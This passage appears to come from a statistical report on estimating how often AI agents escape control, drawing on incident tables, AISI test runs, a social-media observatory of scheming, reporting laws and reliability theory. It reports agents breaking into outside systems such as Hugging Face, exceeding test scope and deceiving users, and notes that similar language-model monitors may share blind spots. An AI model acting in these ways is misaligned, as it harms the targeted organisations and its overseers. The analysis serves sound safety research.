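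The last two cases happened after companies had started watching more closely. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI detected the September case within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in. In October, Epoch AI, a research organisation, noticed suspicious activity on its site. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that the activity came from agents in an experiment by Trajectory Labs, which identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI couldn't confirm that independently.

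If an analyst had looked at the empty record on 1 July and taken p to be 1, they would have put the upper bound for the preceding months at 3.0 events, fewer than the four now known. They would have been wrong to assume that somebody was looking. All four cases since July were discovered quickly because a target or a monitoring team noticed something unusual. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it already used AI to defend itself, and that similar intrusions elsewhere could have done more damage. A less well-defended organisation might never have detected the agent.

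The table is also far from complete. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the attorney general's office, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, most of which had not been public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety.

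If the two figures count the same kind of event, at most 34% of the incidents that OpenAI knew about were public. The public share of all such incidents, p, would be lower if the company missed some. If it noticed only half of them, p would be at most 17%.

### Correcting for reporting delay

Recent months look quieter than they were because some of their incidents are not public yet. Statisticians call such data right-truncated. If a flood was too small to appear in a town's minutes, a hydrologist can still count that year as one below the threshold, but an incident that has not yet been reported is missing from the data altogether, and nobody knows how many such incidents there are.

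The usual correction needs the distribution of delays. Let G(a) be the share of eventually public events that become public within a days. Events that happened a days ago then produce, on average, λEp × G(a) public reports by today. If n of them are public, the estimate of how many will eventually be public is

n/G(a).

Scaling six clotting reports up to ten, in the section on vaccines, was a calculation of this kind.

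The table uses 16 November as the current date, so events from September and October are between 16 and 76 days old. Two of the incidents happened in those months. Four of the eight delays are 27 days or less, and the other four are more than 76 days. Averaged over the two months, 48% of the delays would already have elapsed, so the estimate for that period is 2/0.48, or about four incidents.

That estimate is too low because the delays in the table are themselves truncated. An incident from October with a delay of 100 days cannot be in the table yet, so short delays are overrepresented. The standard correction starts at the longest delay and works down. At each delay, the analyst takes the cases that had that delay or a shorter one and that happened long enough ago for a delay of that length to have been observed. The proportion of these cases with a shorter delay gives one factor.

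Four cases qualify at 145 days, and three of those had shorter delays, which gives a factor of 3/4. The factor is also 3/4 at 123 and 106 days, and it is 2/3 at 89 days. Multiplying the four factors gives an estimate that 28% of delays are shorter than 89 days, compared with 50% in the raw table. Continuing the calculation to the 27-day delay and averaging over September and October gives an elapsed share of about 27%. The estimate becomes 2/0.27, or between seven and eight incidents, of which five or six would still be undisclosed.

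With only eight cases, the result is very fragile. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so chance variation in that count alone would allow up to 27 incidents. The delays are just as uncertain. The four cases from before July all had delays longer than 76 days, so using only those makes the elapsed share zero and gives no estimate. The four cases since July all had delays of less than a month, so using only those would imply that almost nothing from September is still hidden.

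This split may exist because developers have been finding and disclosing incidents faster since the Hugging Face incident, in which case the old delays no longer apply. It may also exist because some incidents from recent months have yet to be disclosed. We won't be able to tell until about spring 2027, when incidents from the autumn will be as old as the wiki episode was when it became public.

The correction would not have helped on 1 July, since zero divided by any positive share is still zero. It adjusts only for late reports, so p still has to account for events that never become public.

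### A rate from 122 test runs

Unlike the list of cases, the July tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, provide a denominator. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%).

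AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 with automated scanning and expert reading, so p should be high within this set of runs. But the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anything built to watch the evaluation. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

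The number of events depends heavily on the unit of counting. AISI catalogued 19 actions across 10 runs. These actions formed a few connected behaviours and made up one declared security incident. A database could reasonably record any of these totals, so a count without a stated unit can't be compared with another.

The 8% is also an average over very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
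|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The interval for Mythos 5 is about 10% to 36%. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% for the other five models together. If AISI had run Mythos 5 in half of the tests instead of a third, the overall figure would have been higher even if no model had behaved differently.

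These intervals assume independent runs, but the runs affected one another. One agent publicly left accounts and materials for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. If, in the extreme case, all nine Mythos runs followed from a single event, the test would contain two independent events, one for each model. The rate of such events would be 1.6%, with an interval from 0.2% to 5.8%.

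More runs would narrow the interval, but the estimate would still apply only to the conditions of the test. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

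Anthropic's search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about 4 in 100,000, which is roughly one two-thousandth of AISI's figure. The two figures count slightly different events, since Anthropic included only actual access to outside systems and AISI also included failed attempts. Most of the gap, though, is probably because fewer of Anthropic's runs gave the agent an opportunity to reach outside systems. Anthropic's incidents happened in a partner's test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. If 1% of the 141,006 runs took place in such an environment, the rate among those runs would be about 0.4%, a hundred times the overall rate.

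Neither figure applies to ordinary customers, who use models with the filters on and mostly give them tasks that can be solved. To estimate a rate for these customers, a developer would have to search a random sample of their agents' logs.

### Incidents that users posted on X

The only long public series on ordinary use comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs with funding from AISI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the method. The researchers look for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intended, and for related behaviour that is either covert or contrary to those intentions. Examples include agents that deleted files after being blocked from doing so or claimed to have finished work they hadn't done.

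The researchers collected posts from X that mentioned AI together with a term for misbehaviour or alarm and that included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts and was told to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and gave each post a score of up to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence, and scheming or something close to it has to be more plausible than mundane explanations. The researchers then merged reports of the same event and removed reports of experiments.

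| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

Most of the 698 cases are marginal on the researchers' scale, with 516 scoring 5 and only 30 scoring 7 or more. The harm was usually limited or easy to reverse, though some users permanently lost data.

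The posts are difficult to check because a screenshot can be faked, and the person who posts it may have misunderstood what happened or left out the instructions that caused it. The scoring prompt lowers the scores of doubtful cases, but the researchers did not routinely contact anyone and accept that some reports may not be authentic. They compare the result to medicine reporting schemes, in which individual reports are also unverified.

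Claude and two experts scored the same 52 posts as a test of the scoring. Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly better than the experts' agreement with each other, at 0.70. This suggests that Claude scores clear examples well, but 52 posts are too few to measure rare errors. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and Claude had scored every one correctly, its error rate on irrelevant posts could still be as high as about 5.8%, by the rule of three. Across 183,420 posts, that rate would produce more than 10,000 false incidents, far more than the 895 posts that scored 5 or more. Checking a random sample of those 895 with the people who posted them would test the count far better.

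Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Chance can't explain this rise, and neither can a change of scorer, since the same model did the scoring throughout. To allow for growing attention, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare it with the rise in posts that passed the first screening (1.7-fold) and in negative posts about AI in general (1.3-fold).

Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives 2.9. Growth in the number of reports is the product of growth in λ, exposure E and p, so if the 1.7 exactly captured the change in p, the 2.9 would be the combined growth in λ and E. Nobody has counted how many tasks people gave to agents in those months. If that number grew by a factor of 2.9, an agent was no more likely to misbehave during a task in March than in October. The paper mentions greater use as a possible cause.

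The 1.7 figure is also a poor measure of p. It measures how much people on X talked about AI misbehaving, and 99.5% of the posts behind it did not qualify as credible reports, whereas p depends on whether a particular user notices what an agent did, takes a screenshot and posts it. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the cases recorded in 2026. Those developers could start posting more or fewer incidents without much effect on the total amount of discussion.

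Better evidence alone could produce the remaining increase. If, for example, the share of incident posts with a screenshot clear enough to score 5 rose from 20% to 58%, the count would rise 2.9 times with no change in the number of incidents posted. Such a change could have a large effect because three quarters of the incidents only just reached the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that more reporting of high-quality evidence might be part of the explanation.

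The correction might instead remove too much. A striking incident provokes many posts, so more incidents may have caused some of the growth in discussion. Discussion also grows with the number of users, so the 1.7 partly measures exposure. The true change in λ could therefore be larger or smaller than 2.9, and the comparison does not establish that λ rose.

A better control would be a different kind of event that the same people report in the same way. The researchers could count screenshots of agents making ordinary mistakes, such as writing code that doesn't run, using an equally strict standard of evidence. If those also rose 4.9-fold, greater use and better reporting would probably explain both increases. If they rose only twofold, that would strongly suggest that covert or disobedient behaviour had become more common relative to ordinary errors.

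0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an anonymous summary, gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up 93.67% from an implied 158 in June. News outlets around the world reported the increase, and the OECD's automated monitor recorded it as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
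| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 9 July to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The last row comes from The Insider's *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*. If the method stayed the same, July had no more incidents a day than the month to 12 March, and the doubling since June mostly reversed an earlier fall. The difference between 10.0 and 11.3 incidents a day could easily be chance. Extrapolating from the winter's fivefold growth would have predicted far more incidents by the summer.

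Publicity may account for some of the rise in July. The count for 9 July–7 August is 32 higher than the count for calendar July, so the first week of August had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. Hugging Face's disclosure came between those two periods, on 16 July. Users who had just read about agents escaping control may have been quicker to recognise and post their own cases, as doctors were with bowel obstructions after the warning about the rotavirus vaccine. But agents may also have misbehaved more often, and the daily counts can't separate the two effects.

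Some kinds of behaviour rarely reach the Observatory, however common they are. If an agent successfully deceives its user, the user has nothing to post. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear case of a model giving a false account of its own reasoning, and suggest such cases may be too subtle to notice outside experiments. Because the series depends on users' posts, it was also unlikely to pick up the breaches in the first table, where the agents were working for their own developers.

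### What the law requires companies to report

Compulsory reporting might have been expected to fill that gap, but most of the 2026 cases fall below the thresholds that legislators chose.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Loss of control, or unauthorised access to model weights, if it results in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery |
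| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay |
| New York, RAISE Act | Broadly the same kinds of incident as in California | 72 hours |

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. The intrusion killed and injured nobody. The test for deception in SB 53, the Act described at the start of the report, doesn't easily cover the incident either, because it excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. A Californian register of critical incidents could therefore have been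 empty throughout July without anyone breaking the law.

The EU threshold is also high. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines by the kinds of harm in the table. OpenAI reported the German wiki incident, but Hennis doubts that it had to, because nobody died, infrastructure kept running and filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages barely counts as serious harm to property. The European Commission hasn't said when it received the report or under which provision OpenAI made it. GovAI notes that OpenAI also notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident.

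Voluntary filings of this kind make the record harder to interpret. If one developer reports events below the threshold and another reports only those that meet it, the first will appear to have the more dangerous agents. Hennis suggests that OpenAI had a particular reason to file, since it had just said publicly that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. Reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing under the Act's accompanying industry code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025.

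New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of these cases. Its shorter deadline will reduce the delay between discovery and the report to the state, but most of the time in the first table's longest delays probably passed before discovery. OpenAI learned of the Medicare portal case more than six weeks after it happened, so a 72-hour deadline would have started only then.

### Whether near misses should count

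*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. One of the AISI agents tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and a volunteer maintainer refused it. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. Under a law that counts only injuries, such an event adds nothing to the record, though it provides much the same information about the agent as a success would.

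There were warnings of this kind before the Hugging Face intrusion. IST reports that earlier OpenAI models had encountered the same weakness in their test environment and given up. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* relays a finding that OpenAI employees had seen signs of uncontrolled behaviour among the company's most advanced agents weeks before the attack. If developers had been required to report such episodes, an outside body might have asked other companies to search their logs in June instead of July.

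Near misses are also more numerous than harmful events, which makes changes in their rate easier to detect. Suppose a year brings 100 near misses and two harmful events. The 95% interval for the two harmful events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range, so a doubling the next year could not be detected. The interval for the 100 near misses runs from 81 to 122, which is narrow enough to make a doubling obvious.

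However, estimating harm from near misses requires knowing what share of them end in harm, and that share can change. Suppose there are 100 near misses a year and one in fifty ends in harm, which makes two harmful events. If agents became better at finishing what they start, the share might rise to one in ten. Near misses could then fall to 50 while harmful events rose to five. Volcanologists face the same problem when they extrapolate from medium eruptions to the largest ones, but AI agents change faster than volcanoes because they are upgraded every few months.

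GovAI recommends extending compulsory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second change may matter more, because most of the cases in the first table arose in those settings. According to Hennis, developers who sign the EU's code of practice must already consider near misses when they reassess their safety measures, but they don't have to report them.

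A lower threshold means more screening. The Observatory had to screen 263 posts that looked relevant for each incident it accepted. Its software could do this with little effort, but a regulator that has to read and follow up company reports can't. It is also hard to decide what should count. AISI says that agents often explore a test environment to see what they can reach. If every blocked attempt counted, one developer's routine testing could generate thousands of reports a week, and the few that mattered would be easy to miss.

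Requiring companies to report near misses might even lower p. Companies have to report only what they discover, so punishing them for each discovery gives them a reason to search less. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine industries and found that few try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, because the prospect of fines deters the people who know what happened from reporting it. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. GovAI proposes a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, along with rules on which data developers must keep.

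Aviation shows that p can be high when reporting is easy and safe. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. The regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff, and reports from one group often add detail to another's. But a bird strike is much easier to identify than an agent probing a network, and the pilot usually has no reason to hide it.

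Changing the reporting threshold would also make earlier and later counts hard to compare, as it did for driverless cars in 2025, unless regulators counted the more serious incidents separately. Regulators would also need the number of agent runs, broken down by whether the agent had internet access and which safeguards were on. Without the number of runs, a developer that reports 40 near misses from a million closely monitored runs would look worse than one that reports four from a thousand.

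## AI catastrophes that have not happened

No public record clearly contains an AI catastrophe, defined here as a single event in which an AI system kills at least 100 people, though that depends on what counts as AI. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after automatic flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and each crash killed more than 150 people. The software followed fixed rules, so most people wouldn't call it AI, but under a looser definition both crashes would count as AI catastrophes.

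Underreporting is a smaller problem for catastrophes than for any other AI harm in this report, because people notice a hundred deaths. But they may not connect the deaths with AI. If someone used a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen, investigators might never see the conversations, or might take the outbreak for a natural one. If investigators would recognise AI's part in half of all catastrophes, p is 0.5 and the upper bound doubles. Uncertainty about p could change the estimates for chatbots and mild vaccine reactions a hundredfold or more, but for catastrophes it matters less than the choice of exposure and the pace at which AI systems change.

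### Per year or per task

Chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022, about four years, without a catastrophe. With p = 1, the zero-count bound is 3.0/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year would be 53%, so this record can't rule out a risk that high.

We can also measure exposure by use instead of time. If people gave AI systems 2 trillion tasks in those four years, the upper bound is 1.5 catastrophes per trillion tasks. If 1 trillion of those tasks came in the last year and use grows tenfold next year, the use-based bound rises from 1.5 to 15 catastrophes a year, while the time-based bound stays the same.

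| What stays constant | Bound from the quiet record | Most catastrophes to expect next year |
|---|---|---|
| The rate per year | 0.75 per year | 0.75 |
| The rate per task | 1.5 per trillion tasks | 15 |

Both bounds come from the same count of zero, and we can't tell from that count which rate is constant. That depends on how a catastrophe would happen. If the danger is an agent making a disastrous mistake while running a power grid, ten times as many such agents should mean roughly ten times the risk. If the danger is a terrorist who needs help with a weapon, the risk doesn't grow when more office workers use AI to summarise documents. And if the danger arises when a developer releases a model with some new ability, it makes most sense to measure the rate per release. Thirty major releases without a catastrophe would give a bound of 10% per release.

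### When weaker models supplied most of the exposure

All of these bounds assume that old and new systems are equally dangerous. A 2022 chatbot that couldn't help anyone make a weapon would have a clean record however many people used it, so its record can't be used to estimate the risk from a model that can.

An analyst can throw away all exposure from older models, but a discount is less wasteful. Let wᵢ be the risk per task of model generation i, as a fraction of the current generation's risk. If generation i has done Eᵢ tasks and the current rate is λ, the expected number of catastrophes so far is λ Σ wᵢEᵢ. The bound on the current rate is then

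λ = 3.0/(p Σ wᵢEᵢ).

Suppose the current generation is only a few months old and has done 0.1 trillion of the 2 trillion tasks. The table uses p = 1.

| Generation | Tasks, trillions | Each a tenth as risky as the next | Only the current one can cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.2 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Previous | 0.7 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Current | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Effective exposure | 2.0 | 0.182 | 0.100 |
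| Bound per trillion tasks | 1.5 | 16.5 | 30 |

The tenfold discount raises the bound by a factor of 11. If the next generation is ten times riskier again, the bound before its release is 165 per trillion.

The weights can also exceed 1 if newer models have better safeguards and are safer per task. In that case, a year of older models running without a catastrophe is stronger evidence of safety than the same amount of use of newer models would be. But the weights can't be estimated from the absence of catastrophes, because any set of weights is consistent with zero catastrophes if the rate λ is low enough. They have to come from tests of what each generation of models can do.

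### What failure-free running can establish

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before it arose for AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure, which is far too few for a good estimate.

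Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment, five fixes cut a program's failure probability per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes in total to meet the target, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Large faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability by less.

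Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Assume that failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and start from ignorance, with every value of λ equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability density of λ is t₀exp(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that density gives

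t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only a 50% chance of another thousand, and an engineer who wants a median of a billion hours before the first failure needs a billion failure-free hours of testing. Four years without an AI catastrophe would give a 50% chance of four more. If we count tasks instead, with 2 trillion completed so far and 10 trillion expected next year, the chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe would be 2/12, or 17%. This is a poor forecast, because hardly anyone knows so little that they find huge values of λ as plausible as small ones, but it does show how little evidence of safety the period without a catastrophe provides by itself.

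AI can accumulate operating hours much faster than flight software. Ten million copies of a model running at once would accumulate 10 billion hours in six weeks. But these would be hours of real use, so the public would be taking part in the test. Extra copies also do not help show that the worldwide rate of catastrophes is below a limit, because doubling the number of copies doubles the exposure each year but halves the rate allowed per copy. If society would tolerate one catastrophe in 1,000 years, the zero-count bound would reach that level only after 3,000 years without one.

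Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the billion-to-one target needs about 1.3 years of testing. Some AI decisions may fit this exception. For example, a developer can test millions of times whether a model refuses a request for a dangerous recipe. The exception doesn't cover an agent whose task takes days and involves other people.

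Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the limit on how much dependability anyone can demonstrate varies with the system and the evidence available. They reject a common reading of their original paper, that it set a fixed numerical limit. They also note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, which shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment can be trusted.

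### Adding a modest prior claim

If operating history can't support a strong claim alone, an assessor can combine it with other evidence. The usual Bayesian method requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify for a rare event. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement that the assessor can defend, such as 90% confidence that the rate is below some figure. The assessor then reports the least favourable result across all priors consistent with that statement.

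Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. They supposed that a company has confidence θ, before road testing, that its cars meet an engineering goal g, and wants to show that the death rate is below a less demanding limit L. In the worst case, the remaining probability, 1 − θ, sits just above L. A car like that breaks the limit while being as hard as possible to distinguish from one that meets it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below L is

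θ exp(−gn) / (θ exp(−gn) + (1 − θ) exp(−Ln)).

Let L be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let g be a hundredth of that. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the cars' rate is no higher than g (θ = 0.9), the odds that the cars meet the limit L start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so driving without a death has to improve the odds by a factor of 2.1. That takes 69 million miles, compared with 275 million under the classical method. With θ = 0.1 the requirement rises to 476 million miles, so a weak prior claim requires more driving than the classical method. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than g, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

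Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use a different prior claim, the probability P₀ that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Nobody can credibly say that about a large neural network. The nearest equivalent for AI is incapacity: however people use the model, it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. If it does have the ability, let s be its chance of getting through a quiet period like the one observed. The chance of getting through a further period with r times as much use is

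(P₀ + (1 − P₀)s^(1+r)) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)s).

Because s is unknown, the method uses the value that gives the lowest result. For P₀ = 0.5 and r = 1, that value is s = 0.41, which gives 83%.

| Prior chance that the model cannot cause a catastrophe | Chance of a quiet year, same use | Chance of a quiet year, ten times the use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

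All six figures assume that one year has passed without a catastrophe. In the middle row, that year raises the assessor's probability from 50% to 83% if use stays the same. If use grows tenfold, the figure falls most of the way back to 50%. In the bottom row, the figures come almost entirely from the tests of incapacity.

Taking the worst case over s guards against the easy mistake of assuming that a dangerous AI would cause a catastrophe almost at once. Under that assumption, which may seem pessimistic, a single quiet year nearly proves that the AI is safe. A danger is hardest to rule out when it had a fair chance of staying hidden so far.

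### When the system changes

The prior claim applies to a particular system, and AI developers replace theirs every few months. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to a new version that is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and if they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed, because the old version had a strong prior claim and the new one has only the assessor's belief that it is no worse.

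Beyond a certain point, more incident-free miles by the old version increase the testing that the new version needs. An extremely good record suggests that the old version was extremely safe, which makes it more likely that the new one, if it is worse at all, lacks whatever made the old one safe. The same applies to chatbots. If early models were too weak to do much damage, we would expect billions of harmless conversations with them, but a stronger model would not have that protection.

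Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much winter driving evidence should count when a car moves to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 clean summer ones. The value of the winter evidence also levels off, so another 100,000 winter scenarios would add little. A fixed weight wᵢ, as in the table of model generations, ignores this levelling off and gives too much credit to a very long old record. Their example also changes only the driving conditions, not the car. When the change is to a more capable AI model, people often dispute whether the new model is "no worse" than the old one.

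One practical response is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that when a new type of airliner enters service, the manufacturer needs enough evidence of safety for the first six months with a few aircraft, not for the airliner's whole working life. Six months without an accident then support a claim about the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that ties staged deployment of driverless cars to conservative bounds of this kind.

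For AI, this would mean letting use grow only about as fast as the clean record does, and at least partly restarting the count with each new model. The approach also relies on early failures being small. A fault in the first few airliners can destroy one aircraft, but if a model could help somebody start an epidemic, limiting it to a thousand users would make the epidemic less likely without making it less deadly.

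### Weighing near misses by how close they came

Analysts can also learn from near misses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this for reactors for decades. According to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an expert committee recommended in 1978 that analysts study these events, called precursors, and the programme began after the accident at Three Mile Island. For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage, given what else was broken or under maintenance at the time. For a faulty component, they estimate how much it raised the probability of core damage while it was out of action. An event generally counts as a precursor if this probability or increase is at least one in a million.

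Suppose that near misses of type i occur at rate λᵢ, and that each has a probability cᵢ of ending in an accident. If every accident has to pass through one of these types, the accident rate is Σ λᵢcᵢ. The number of near misses of each type, divided by exposure, estimates λᵢ. So the accident rate is roughly

(the sum of c over all recorded near misses)/E.

The NRC (1998) defined a yearly index as a sum of this kind and compared it with the core damage rates that engineers had calculated for individual plants. Unlike the zero-count bound, the sum can give a useful estimate even when no accidents have occurred.

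Nuclear plant operators must report certain events to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which received 165 such reports in 2024. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), initial screening removed 141 of them, and nine of the other 24 proved to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that the operator had not reported. One of the ten, a loss of outside power at a Texas reactor, had a 4 in a million probability of leading to core damage.

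Over the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors (near misses), and two of them made up about 65% of the total risk. If those two were equally serious, leaving one unrecorded would have lowered the estimated risk by about a third, but the count of near misses only from 74 to 73.

To do the same for AI, an outside body would need near-miss reports from every major developer, a measure of exposure, an agreed outcome equivalent to core damage, and a model of the steps between each near miss and that outcome. In a hypothetical year with 100 near misses, 90 might each have a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a catastrophe, nine a chance of one in 10,000, and one a chance of one in 100. These chances add up to 1.1% for the year, or about one catastrophe every 90 years, and the most dangerous near miss contributes 91% of the total. If expert estimates for that near miss range from one in 10,000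 to one in ten, the total ranges from 0.1% to 10% a year.

People are likely to disagree widely about how close an AI incident came to catastrophe. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work from detailed models of each plant, whose pumps and generators have known failure rates. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, there was no comparable model for estimating the chance that the intrusion would end in mass death. Some people would put it at practically zero, because the agents were trying to do well in a test and had no reason to kill anyone. Others would answer that a catastrophe would start with the same behaviour in a more capable agent that had access to something more dangerous than datasets. The incident logs can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what future agents will want and be able to do.

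Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards can also give a figure that is far too low. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini warn against assuming this for backup versions of software, because an input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, and so is likely to make the next fail too. If 1% of dangerous actions are hard to detect, and each safeguard independently misses half of those, all three miss about one action in 800, even though each can still have an overall miss rate of one in 100. Three monitors built on similar language models could easily share such blind spots.

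The method has had critics even when applied to reactors. A detailed critique of an early precursor study, held in the NRC's documents, examines the incompleteness of the event reports, the standard accident sequences and the hidden assumptions in the statistics. The method's total can also overestimate future risk, because operators repair the faults that near misses reveal. It also leaves out any catastrophe that occurs without a recognisable near miss.

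### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the historical record understates the risk of events that could wipe out humanity, because no one would be left to record one that did. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening in each of 200 possible histories, and leaves no survivors nine times out of ten when it happens. On average, the event doesn't happen in 100 histories, and it happens but leaves survivors in ten. People are therefore alive in 110 histories, and only 10 of those, or 9%, include the event, so anyone who took that share as the event's probability would greatly underestimate the true 50%.

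In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas disputes that our inability to observe a catastrophe with no survivors biases our estimates as survivorship bias does. The answer depends on whether our own survival counts as evidence. If an event that leaves no survivors has probability R, the chance that we are here with a clean record is 1 − R. This chance falls as R rises, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning a clean record is evidence against a high R. But if we take it as given that observers exist, the chance of a clean record is 1 whatever R is, so the record is not evidence about R.

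For AI, it makes little difference whether our survival counts as evidence about the risk. The dispute doesn't affect estimates for events that kill 100 or even a million people, because plenty of others would remain to record them. For extinction, the probability of surviving four years is 81% if the risk is 5% a year and 99.6% if it is 0.1% a year. Counting survival as evidence therefore multiplies the odds that the risk is 5% rather than 0.1% by 0.82, while ignoring it leaves them unchanged, so four years of survival is little reassurance on either view.

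### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very low estimate of risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this with reference to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

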